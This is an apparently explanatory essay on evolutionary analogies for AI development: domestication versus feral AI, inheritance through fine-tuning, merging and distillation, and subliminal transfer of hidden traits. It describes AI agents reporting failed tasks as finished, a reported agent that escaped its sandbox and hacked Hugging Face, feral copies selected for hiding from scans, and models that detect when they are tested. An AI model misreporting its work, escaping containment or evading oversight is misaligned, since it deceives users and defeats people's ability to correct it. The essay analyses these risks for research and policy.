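The inequality is correct, but only if the agent can tell which crimes nobody will detect. An agent that misjudges this may cost its owner more than it earned. Whether competition favours weaker limits therefore depends on how often customers and the authorities catch offenders and what they do about it.

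### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and some dogs have far more offspring than others, but breeding has produced mostly friendly animals.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise is plausible in the wide sense, which covers every process that meets the three conditions. His second premise, that selection produces selfishness, holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is crucial to which traits result.

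To describe the difference, they use an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolutionary processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. AI development is far from typical natural selection on at least four dimensions:

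| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Changes that developers choose, partly by trial and error |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents, so lineages branch like a tree | From many sources, including competitors |
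| Selection | By conditions that nobody set up to favour particular traits | By developers, customers and regulators who want particular traits |

Inheritance from many sources weakens selection, because a lineage gains little from a good idea if its rivals can adopt it within months. The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Even if all variation were random, people who choose the winners with some foresight would still decide what the process produces.

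Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Animals that escape this control and choose their own mates have gone feral. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most find mates without human help. Today's AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release, copy and retire.

Dog breeders have often favoured obedience, meekness and low aggression, and they have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to similarly weed out models that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power. But some people bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, which would make those systems very dangerous even though they were domesticated.

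This is a good answer to Hendrycks's general argument, but it doesn't address a separate argument, which Boudry and Friederich set aside, that almost any goal gives a capable AI some reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Like Hendrycks, they expect that AIs competing for survival without human control would evolve drives like an animal's and resist attempts to switch them off.

### Breeding for appearances

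Breeders can only select for traits they can observe, and a small example shows what may happen to the others. Suppose four versions of a coding agent each have a quarter of the market. Out of every hundred tasks, two versions finish 70 and the other two finish 80. One version in each pair also reports ten of its failed tasks as finished.

| Version | Tasks really finished | Failures reported as finished | Tasks that appear finished |
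|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Customers can't tell a false report from a finished task, so each version's sales grow or shrink in proportion to the last column. The Price equation gives the result. As *From episodes to populations* explains, it links the change in a trait's average to how far the trait and fitness vary together, which statisticians call their covariance. When all copies are exact, the equation is

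$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness (the number of tasks that appear finished), and a bar means the average over the population. For false reports, the covariance is 25 and the average fitness is 80, so the average number of false reports rises by 25/80, from 5 to about 5.3, in one round of selection. The covariance is also 25 for tasks actually finished, so customers' choices raise that average by the same amount, from 75 to about 75.3.

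After ten rounds, version D has 59% of the market. The average agent appears to finish 85.4 tasks instead of 80, but half of this increase is false reports.

Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, in which an AI that understands how people select it hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, and that in a Darwinian version, selfishness would have to build up over many generations while designers failed to respond. In the example, no agent has to be selfish at the start or want anything. But the customers must never catch a false report, and the resulting agents hide their failures, which is very different from seeking power.

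Suppose instead that customers discover a fraction *c* of the false reports, and that each discovery costs the seller as much as *m* finished tasks would earn. A false report then brings in, on average,

$$(1 - c) - cm = 1 - c(1 + m)$$

This is negative when *c* is greater than 1/(1 + *m*). If one discovery cancels the benefit of four finished tasks, selection works against false reporting when customers catch more than one false report in five. If it cancels the benefit of 99, they need to catch more than one in a hundred.

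### When competition makes things safer

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich's best example is aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety and regulators investigate every accident. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also argue that nuclear power became much safer over the decades, although early critics had expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

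Nobody can hide a plane crash, so in the example's terms *c* is close to one, and *m* is enormous. The people who buy the tickets are also at risk themselves. AI will often lack both advantages. A customer may never learn that an AI agent hid a failure, and when an agent breaks the law on a company's behalf, the victim is usually someone other than the company.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between AI and reactors. The first is that AI has far more uses, which makes it hard for regulators to list everything that could go wrong. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model with many uses will also face many kinds of tests and many people selecting for different things. The second is that engineers understand how a reactor works but not what happens inside a large network. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still got most of what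 they wanted. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But a poisonous potato makes people ill soon after they eat it, and an AI's faults may take much longer to show.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry takes better scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. He cites an argument that competition to release models has also created strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. The scores are encouraging, but they measure how models behave on the tests. They are evidence about how models behave elsewhere only to the extent that the tests catch models that would behave badly there.

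### The breeder and the ecosystem

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may emerge soon. Their two scenarios closely match Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and going feral.

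In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Some of this already happens in AI development. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use repeated variation and selection to improve the instructions given to a model. AutoML-Zero rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations.

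In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria. The classic example is Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of those parasites. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and deception in such settings, even in very simple systems. Such behavior doesn't require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

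Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but disagrees with them about how safe the breeder scenario is. Müller and colleagues argue that animal breeders selected for traits like the taste of milk, which don't affect people's control over the animals, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does. Steven Novella makes a similar point on his blog *NeuroLogica* (The NESS, 2026), writing that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

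Boudry answers that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control now that they beat every human player. This shows that ability need not bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that is good at getting around obstacles can use the same skill to get around its restrictions. The claim about animals is also too simple, since tameness affects control and breeders selected for it. AI developers can likewise select for both ability and obedience, but they then have to measure both.

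Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls AI breeding as a whole. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and different users may select for attention-grabbing content, skill at evading filters or skill at hacking. Boudry replies that it's still breeding when many people do it separately. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog. He thinks that if people breed harmful AIs for profit, the problem resembles addictive cigarettes more than a feral species. The harm may be just as great, but he's right that people would be the cause, and this matters for the remedy because laws can deter a cigarette company but not a virus.

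Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose that a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks and its developer runs 10,000 tests. The chance of seeing even one failure is

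$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

If the model then carries out a billion tasks, it will fail about a thousand times.

Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently dog breeders also judged dogs only by their outward traits. But a dog that attacks without warning is only one animal, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy, and a situation that triggers it in one copy may trigger it in all of them at once.

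Boudry also argues that deployed language models don't truly deceive anyone, because their future spread doesn't depend on how well they do it. This is hard to reconcile with his point that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If companies remove the deception they notice, deceptive behaviour that goes unnoticed is more likely to carry over into later models. No model has to plan this, just as a moth with deceptive markings doesn't plan to fool birds.

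### From breeder to ecosystem

The ecosystem scenario would begin if AI systems started to reproduce without human permission and passed on differences that affected their spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of a deployed system:

| Property | Possible forms |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | The system starts new copies of itself |
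| Inheritance | Memories, instructions, tools or code persist from one copy to the next |
| Variation | The system rewrites its code or instructions, or merges with other models |
| Selection | Rewards, market success, survival or evasion decide which copies last |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's own procedures |

Many AI systems already have some of these properties. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, an agent that improves its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. These changes give it variation and something to pass on, but they don't produce copies of it.

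Copying may be the easiest part of evolution to add to AI systems. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which they spread to other computers by exploiting security flaws. They say these abilities did not evolve but could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Readers of Boudry's second post pointed to a recent incident. By one reader's account, an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. As described, the incident shows that an agent can get past containment, but not that there is a population of agents that inherit what helped earlier ones spread.

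Feral AIs would also need somewhere to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes, so a copy could not hide on an ordinary hacked laptop. The first feral systems would probably use much smaller models, steal time on large computers, or consist of instructions and memory that call on a company's model over the internet, which the company could cut off. Rana and Singh propose limits that apply to this stage. They would ban agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves, and they want developers to be able to revoke versions of an agent. They also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry.

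Partial containment would also select for the copies that evade it. Suppose there are a billion feral copies and one in a thousand can hide from a scanning program. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the hidden ones. After three scans, about a thousand of each remain, and if the survivors multiply, half of the new population will be able to hide. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. For this reason, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised and complete.

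Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He foresees a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting the feral ones, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions as an exception that our ancestors drove many large animals to extinction, but he answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have tame AIs. This is reasonable as long as the tame AIs are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and remain tame.

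Feral AIs would start out with traits people had selected. A reader of Boudry's first post pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because people selectively bred their ancestors. An AI that escaped after years of selection for helpfulness might stay helpful for a while. How long would depend on how much helpfulness hindered it in the competition to spread.

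Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so they disagree mostly about urgency. Müller and colleagues argue that when some experts think society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst case without waiting for proof. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. His objection is weaker against a ban on self-replicating agents, since few of AI's expected benefits depend on them.

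### What dogs suggest about training

Some writers also think that training a single model by gradient descent resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose both the environment and the reward. Developers decide what text and tasks a model is trained on and which answers count as good. Dog breeders likewise decided where the dogs lived and which behaviours to breed for.

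Selective breeding succeeds when it produces the traits breeders want, whether or not it maximises the animals' genetic fitness. Dog breeders wanted good companions and working animals, and by that standard dogs turned out rather well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and human faces trigger a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most breeds rarely attack people without provocation, and the main exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression.

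Developers also have an advantage over parents because they can choose what to reward. Parents can't change the rewards built into a child's brain, some of which encourage bad behaviour by making bullying or cheating feel good. A developer can decide never to reward either. Breeders have used the same freedom to produce animals that wouldn't survive in the wild, such as dogs small enough to fit in a teacup.

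But gradient descent differs from breeding in two ways that should help developers. It calculates improvements, whereas breeders have to wait for them to appear, and it isn't limited by what a genome can specify. No breeder could give dogs an inborn idea of "what people would want from an ideal companion", but developers can try to connect a model's behaviour to such ideas once it has learned them from text. In these respects, gradient descent is more like learning in a brain.

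None of this guarantees a good result. Developers choose the reward but don't directly choose what the model learns from it, and some chatbots have learned to flatter their users. Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far more widely than a few bad experiences usually change a person's. For example, training GPT-4o on flawed code made it hostile. And a friendly temperament may not be enough in something much more powerful than a dog, since a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace them with people who played with it more.

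Dogs are also easier to judge than AI models. An owner who lives with a dog sees most of what it does, while developers see only a small part of what a model does in use. A dog doesn't know when someone is deciding whether to breed from it, but a capable model may detect when developers are testing it.

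## Reproduction: what one model passes on to the next

Breeding works only because offspring resemble their parents. AI developers make new models from old ones mainly by fine-tuning, merging and distillation, which differ in what they pass on and in how many parents a model can have.

### Copies, mixtures and pupils

In fine-tuning, the new model starts as an exact copy of a single parent model, and further training changes its weights. The closest biological analogy would be cloning an adult animal together with its memories.

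Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging them. For *n* parents, each weight of the child is

$$w_{\text{child}} = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n = 1$$

where the *a*'s are the parents' shares. Sexual reproduction doesn't blend genes in this way. A child gets each copy of a gene from one parent or the other, whereas averaging a weight of 0.8 with one of 0.2 gives 0.5, a value neither parent had. Merging also normally requires parents with the same architecture and a common ancestor. In networks trained from different random weights, the weight at a given position does a different job in each, and an average of the two may do neither. Animals of different species face a similar barrier.

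Merging is common. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) traced the ancestry of models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of 143 descendants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 81 came from merging and 62 from fine-tuning a single parent.

Distillation copies no weights, so the student can differ from its teacher in size and architecture, and it can have any number of teachers. Distillation is closer to schooling than to parentage. The student usually already has a parent, the model whose weights it started from.

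All of these methods can pass on what the older model has learned. Most animals can't do this through their genes, because learning doesn't rewrite the DNA in their eggs or sperm. A model has no separate genome. Training changes the same weights that developers copy, so the child inherits skills, biases and security flaws that the parent acquired. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought living things inherited acquired traits like this. He was mostly wrong about animals, but some bacteria store pieces of DNA from viruses that attack them and pass the resulting immunity to their descendants.

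Kinship matters even in distillation. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), student models attempted problems while a teacher model rated each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. One student with 7 billion weights learned less from a 14-billion-weight teacher with a different ancestor than from a smaller teacher that shared the student's ancestor, although the larger teacher was clearly better at mathematics. The related teachers were typically made by giving the student more reinforcement learning, so in these cases the parent was learning from its own child.

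Related teachers also passed on abilities outside the subject being taught. Students that trained with them only on mathematics came close to the teachers' level in programming too. Weaknesses spread in the same way. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score.

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on traits that don't appear in its outputs. They told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Computer code and written-out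 reasoning also carried traits, and a model with emergent misalignment passed on some of its hostility through numbers.

The effect appeared when teacher and student had the same starting weights, and mostly failed to appear between different models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher is the starting model after a small training step towards some goal, such as liking owls. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, that step cannot move it further from that goal.

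A network with two weights shows why. Suppose the number it writes is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and its liking for owls is *w*₂. Owl training raises the teacher's *w*₂ by 1, which also raises the number it writes by 1. The student is trained only on that number, so it has to raise its own by 1. Gradient descent splits the change equally, adding 0.5 to each weight, so the student's liking for owls rises by 0.5. If the student's number is instead *w*₁ − *w*₂, gradient descent raises it by 1 by adding 0.5 to *w*₁ and subtracting 0.5 from *w*₂, so the student's liking for owls falls by 0.5. In a large network, the starting weights determine how each output depends on each weight, which is why the teacher's and student's starting weights have to match.

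The theorem covers only a small training step and sets no minimum size for the effect, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will inherit. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a model to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training data, the student inherited almost nothing. Different models represent "owl" by different vectors, which would explain why the trait doesn't pass between them.

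A model's liking for owls could affect the numbers it writes through a meaningful association, just as a model that likes cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives, or through an accident of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They concluded that accidental links play a key role, and suggested that number lists from a model that likes tigers and one that likes lions therefore need not be similar.

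That last suggestion goes too far for at least some traits. Zhao and Zhong (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026) found that related traits often shift a model's numbers in similar ways, and that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, some trait other than the teacher's own gained the most, and in 508 of those 678, a closely related trait gained more than the teacher's. Inheritance through this channel is therefore unreliable, but its errors are less random than genetic mutations because they tend towards similar traits.

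A judge model's scores may be enough to pass a trait to a student model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge's hidden trait after training only on its own outputs, which the judge had scored. The part of the score that reflected the trait was only a tenth to a hundredth as large as the rest. Rewards carry little information, as Turing said, but some of it may be unintended by the teacher.

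These effects are fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the transfer through numbers when they trained a small adapter, but not when they trained all of a model's weights. The transfer also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of answers when given the same opening instruction as in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"), but in only 13% when given none. Developers who train all the weights may see little of the effect. Cloud and colleagues did find it in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, including whether it trains all the weights.

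### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples (15 questions with six answers each) in which every answer named the owl. This model then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter kept only the continuations made up of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, had it write numbers to train the next fresh copy, and so on. They ran three lineages and asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

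They also measured a trace of the trait inside each model. Owl training had moved the teachers' internal activity in a certain direction, and the trace is how far a later model's activity had moved in that direction.

| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal trace, compared with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21% | 56–58% |

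Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training material changed from text about owls to numbers. After that the trace faded slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.11 for generation *k*. Doubling the number of generations reduces the trace by about 7%, since 2^−0.11 ≈ 0.93. If this pattern continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45% of the teacher's trace, but ten generations are too few to tell whether it would continue.

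When the researchers removed the usual opening instruction, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the internal trace was still present on every question. The researchers then added the average difference between a tenth-generation model's internal activity and the original model's to the original model's activity. At the strongest dose, and with no opening instruction, the original model now mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, averaged over the three lineages. The trait was present but unexpressed, like the genes for dark fur in a Siamese cat, which are present throughout its body but produce dark fur only in cooler parts such as the ears. A developer who tests a model under only one set of conditions can miss such a trait.

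The three lineages are not typical, because the researchers picked two of them for how much of the teacher's output survived the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in random choices made during training, the surviving share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so its student had little to train on and the trait died out. In biology too, even a useful trait can disappear if its bearer has few offspring.

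An inherited trait could also grow stronger with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including flattery, contempt for people and superstitious optimism, using training text that displayed the trait openly. When each new model started from the original weights and learned from its predecessor's outputs, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. Where it did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one lineage with the superstitious trait ended up answering mostly in good-luck emojis.

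Traits grew much more reliably when each model also kept its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original weights mostly stopped this growth. Acquired traits build up in a lineage when each generation adds to the last one's changes, so developers can limit the build-up by going back to older weights.

### Reconstructing family trees

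Model makers often don't say what their models descend from, and nobody checks the claims of those who do. Ancestry matters for licensing because a model's licence may bind all its descendants. It also matters for security because attack prompts developed on a parent model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on an unrelated model.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations. A gene can come in several versions, called alleles, and two populations that separated recently tend to have each allele at similar frequencies. In PhyloLM, a model corresponds to a population, a prompt to a gene, and a completion of the prompt to an allele. If *P*(*a*|*g*) is how often a model gives completion *a* to prompt *g*, the similarity of models 1 and 2 is

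$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2 \;\cdot\; \sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

and the genetic distance between them is *D* = −ln *S*. Identical models have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0. Suppose three models complete "Add two cups of" with "flour" or "sugar", and "She opened the" with "door" or "window":

| Model | flour | sugar | door | window |
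|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.08. The squares add up to 1.20 for A and 1.04 for B, so

$$S = \frac{1.08}{\sqrt{1.20 \times 1.04}} \approx 0.97, \qquad D \approx 0.03$$

The same calculation gives a distance of 0.37 between B and C and 0.59 between A and C. A and B therefore look like close relatives.

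Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts, each a line cut off partway from a solution in a recent mathematics or programming test set. They avoided familiar prompts like "May the force be with" because every model would complete them the same way, which would not help tell the models apart. They sampled each model 32 times on each prompt, then used a standard algorithm from genetics to turn the distances between models into a tree. For five models whose history was public, the mathematics prompts gave the right tree, while the programming prompts gave the right branches but the wrong root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly put members of the same family together.

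The method measures resemblance, which can have causes other than descent. It placed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon models near one another, probably because their developers trained them all on text from the same crawl of the web. It also places every model at the tip of a branch, as if all the ancestors were extinct, although Mistral 7B and many other ancestors are still in use. And because the distance between two models is the same in both directions, the method can't show which came first.

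*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) proposes a way to find the direction of descent. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit the increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent only on the task used to fine-tune it. For each possible parent, the method takes the largest rise on any task and subtracts either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger.

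Suppose a developer trains a base model on mathematics, and its fit to mathematics examples rises by 0.5. The developer then trains the same model on translation, and its fit to translation examples rises by 0.4.

| Proposed parent and child | Change in mathematics | Change in translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model → translation model (correct) | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Base model → translation model | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
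| Translation model → mathematics model | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The method then chooses the tree with the highest total score. On 25 trees of seven or nine models, it picked the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the original training examples, and 56% of the time when they had only similar ones. A method based on resemblance reached 62% and 51% when given the root model, and guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. The new method also needed the root model and the full list of training tasks, and it required that no model be missing.

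A family tree can't represent merged models, because a merged model has several parents and a tree allows only one. Biologists have the same problem with bacteria, which pick up genes from unrelated neighbours.

Distillation leaves traces of the teacher in the student's grammar, but not in its weights. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models by short sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. They tested twelve public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1. For ten of them, this training used no more text from R1. The method picked R1 from a list of candidate teachers for all twelve.

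### Predicting a model from its relatives

Farmers have long predicted an animal's qualities from its pedigree. A bull gives no milk, so breeders judge him by his mother, sisters and daughters. Tamura and colleagues similarly tried to predict how well a new AI model would do on six benchmarks before anyone tested it, using results from 2,934 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Their simplest method predicts a model's answers by averaging those of its relatives. Their main method first gives each model *u* a list of numbers **m**ᵤ summarising its abilities, and each question *i* a matching list **x**ᵢ. It estimates the chance of a correct answer from the product of the two lists, and adjusts both to fit the known results. It also adds a penalty whenever a parent and child have different lists:

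$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\, \lVert \mathbf{m}_u - \mathbf{m}_v \rVert^2$$

Here *A*ᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the models was made from the other and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much weight kinship gets. A new model with no results gets a list close to those of its relatives.

Tamura and colleagues compared both methods with a third that ignored lineage and used facts such as a model's architecture and size. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 would be perfect.

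| Method | 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | 200 models of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the model, without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Fitted lists with the kinship penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |

Not all of the improvement comes from lineage, because the main method also models abilities differently from the lineage-blind one. Compared with ordinary fitted lists without the kinship penalty, the gain was at most 7 to 10 percentage points on certain tasks. In the tuning runs, changing λ from a billionth to a thousandth made almost no difference to how well the method predicted individual answers, which also suggests that the penalty has less effect than it appears to from the table.

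Related models resemble each other more in some abilities than in others. Among the Qwen descendants, the average score of a model's relatives predicted its results on a test of multi-step reasoning fairly well (0.612), but was a poor predictor of how well it followed instructions (0.175). This makes sense because fine-tuning often aims to change how a model follows instructions.

The method helps little with a new architecture that has no relatives, and it treats every link alike, regardless of how much training was behind it. It also can't be used to predict an ability that no relative has. This limits its use in forecasting the most advanced AI, where people most want to know what new abilities the next model will have. It could save a lot of testing when people are choosing among hundreds of variants of an existing model.

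PhyloLM can also predict benchmark scores without information about the models' ancestry. Its distances accounted for about half of the variation in scores, even for model families not used in making the predictions. Models that resemble each other also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured resemblance by how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. Among 38 models, pairs that differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested, though the relationship was modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences made about a tenth fewer errors than equally capable groups. A company that uses one model to check another's work should therefore avoid pairing closely related models.

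### AIs as humanity's descendants

Some people also count AI systems as descendants of the humans who make them. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that culture had become a second line of inheritance alongside genes, and that intelligent machines would eventually carry it on without people. He saw these machines as humanity's children, who would in time take over from their parents.

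Robin Hanson similarly argues that AIs are descendants of the civilisation that makes them, and that much of the fear of AI is fear of how far any future will depart from the present. Biological descendants would also develop values that seem strange or repugnant to people alive today, few of whom would try to prevent that by controlling their great-grandchildren's minds. Hanson thinks AIs deserve similar tolerance.

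Hanson is right that human values have changed a lot and will change again. But each human generation starts with much the same inherited capacities for affection, pain, shame and grief, which probably limit how far values can drift. AIs don't inherit those capacities through genes, and what they have instead depends on how companies train them. Biological descendants also replace their ancestors slowly, after the ancestors have died of other causes. Hanson's argument gives people living now no reason to accept being pushed aside by something built within their lifetimes.

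Descent also doesn't settle whether a successor is worth having, because it is too easy to achieve. Parents hope their children will be happy and decent, but an AI could descend from humanity without being either. A model trained on human writing and then used to defraud pensioners descends from humanity as surely as a kind one does. If an AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with something worthless, it would still be a descendant in Hanson's sense.

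A model that learns from human text receives no weights from people, so the process resembles distillation from millions of teachers who share no starting weights with the student. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden traits mostly failed to pass between different models, and people differ from models far more than models differ from each other. A model should therefore inherit mainly what writing expresses, such as languages, facts, arguments and descriptions of what people want. It has no obvious way to inherit what writers felt but left out. This inference comes from experiments with number lists, and ordinary language may carry more. Vo and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary text passed hidden traits between models with different architectures.

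A fine-tuned model receives all of its parent's weights, and with them any traits that nobody has noticed. A student model can also pick up preferences that its teacher never expressed if the two share an ancestor. Developers also train models on growing amounts of text written by other models, such as the 2.3 million worked solutions used for Olmo 3. As this continues, more of what a new model learns from people will have passed through other models first.

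## Self-modification compared with genetic engineering

When developers fine-tune, merge or distil models, they decide how the new model should differ from the old one. An AI system could also make such changes itself, by rewriting its own code, adjusting its own weights, or designing and training its successor. Writers often compare this self-modification to people editing their own genomes. Both could in principle start a loop in which each generation is clever enough to design a cleverer one.

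### Good's intelligence explosion

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine route and a human route to self-improving intelligence. He thought that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a little more money would get them to "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way past it.

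Good also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

History of Information, in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, traces the modern form of the idea to a paper that Good published in 1965. His argument has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
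2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

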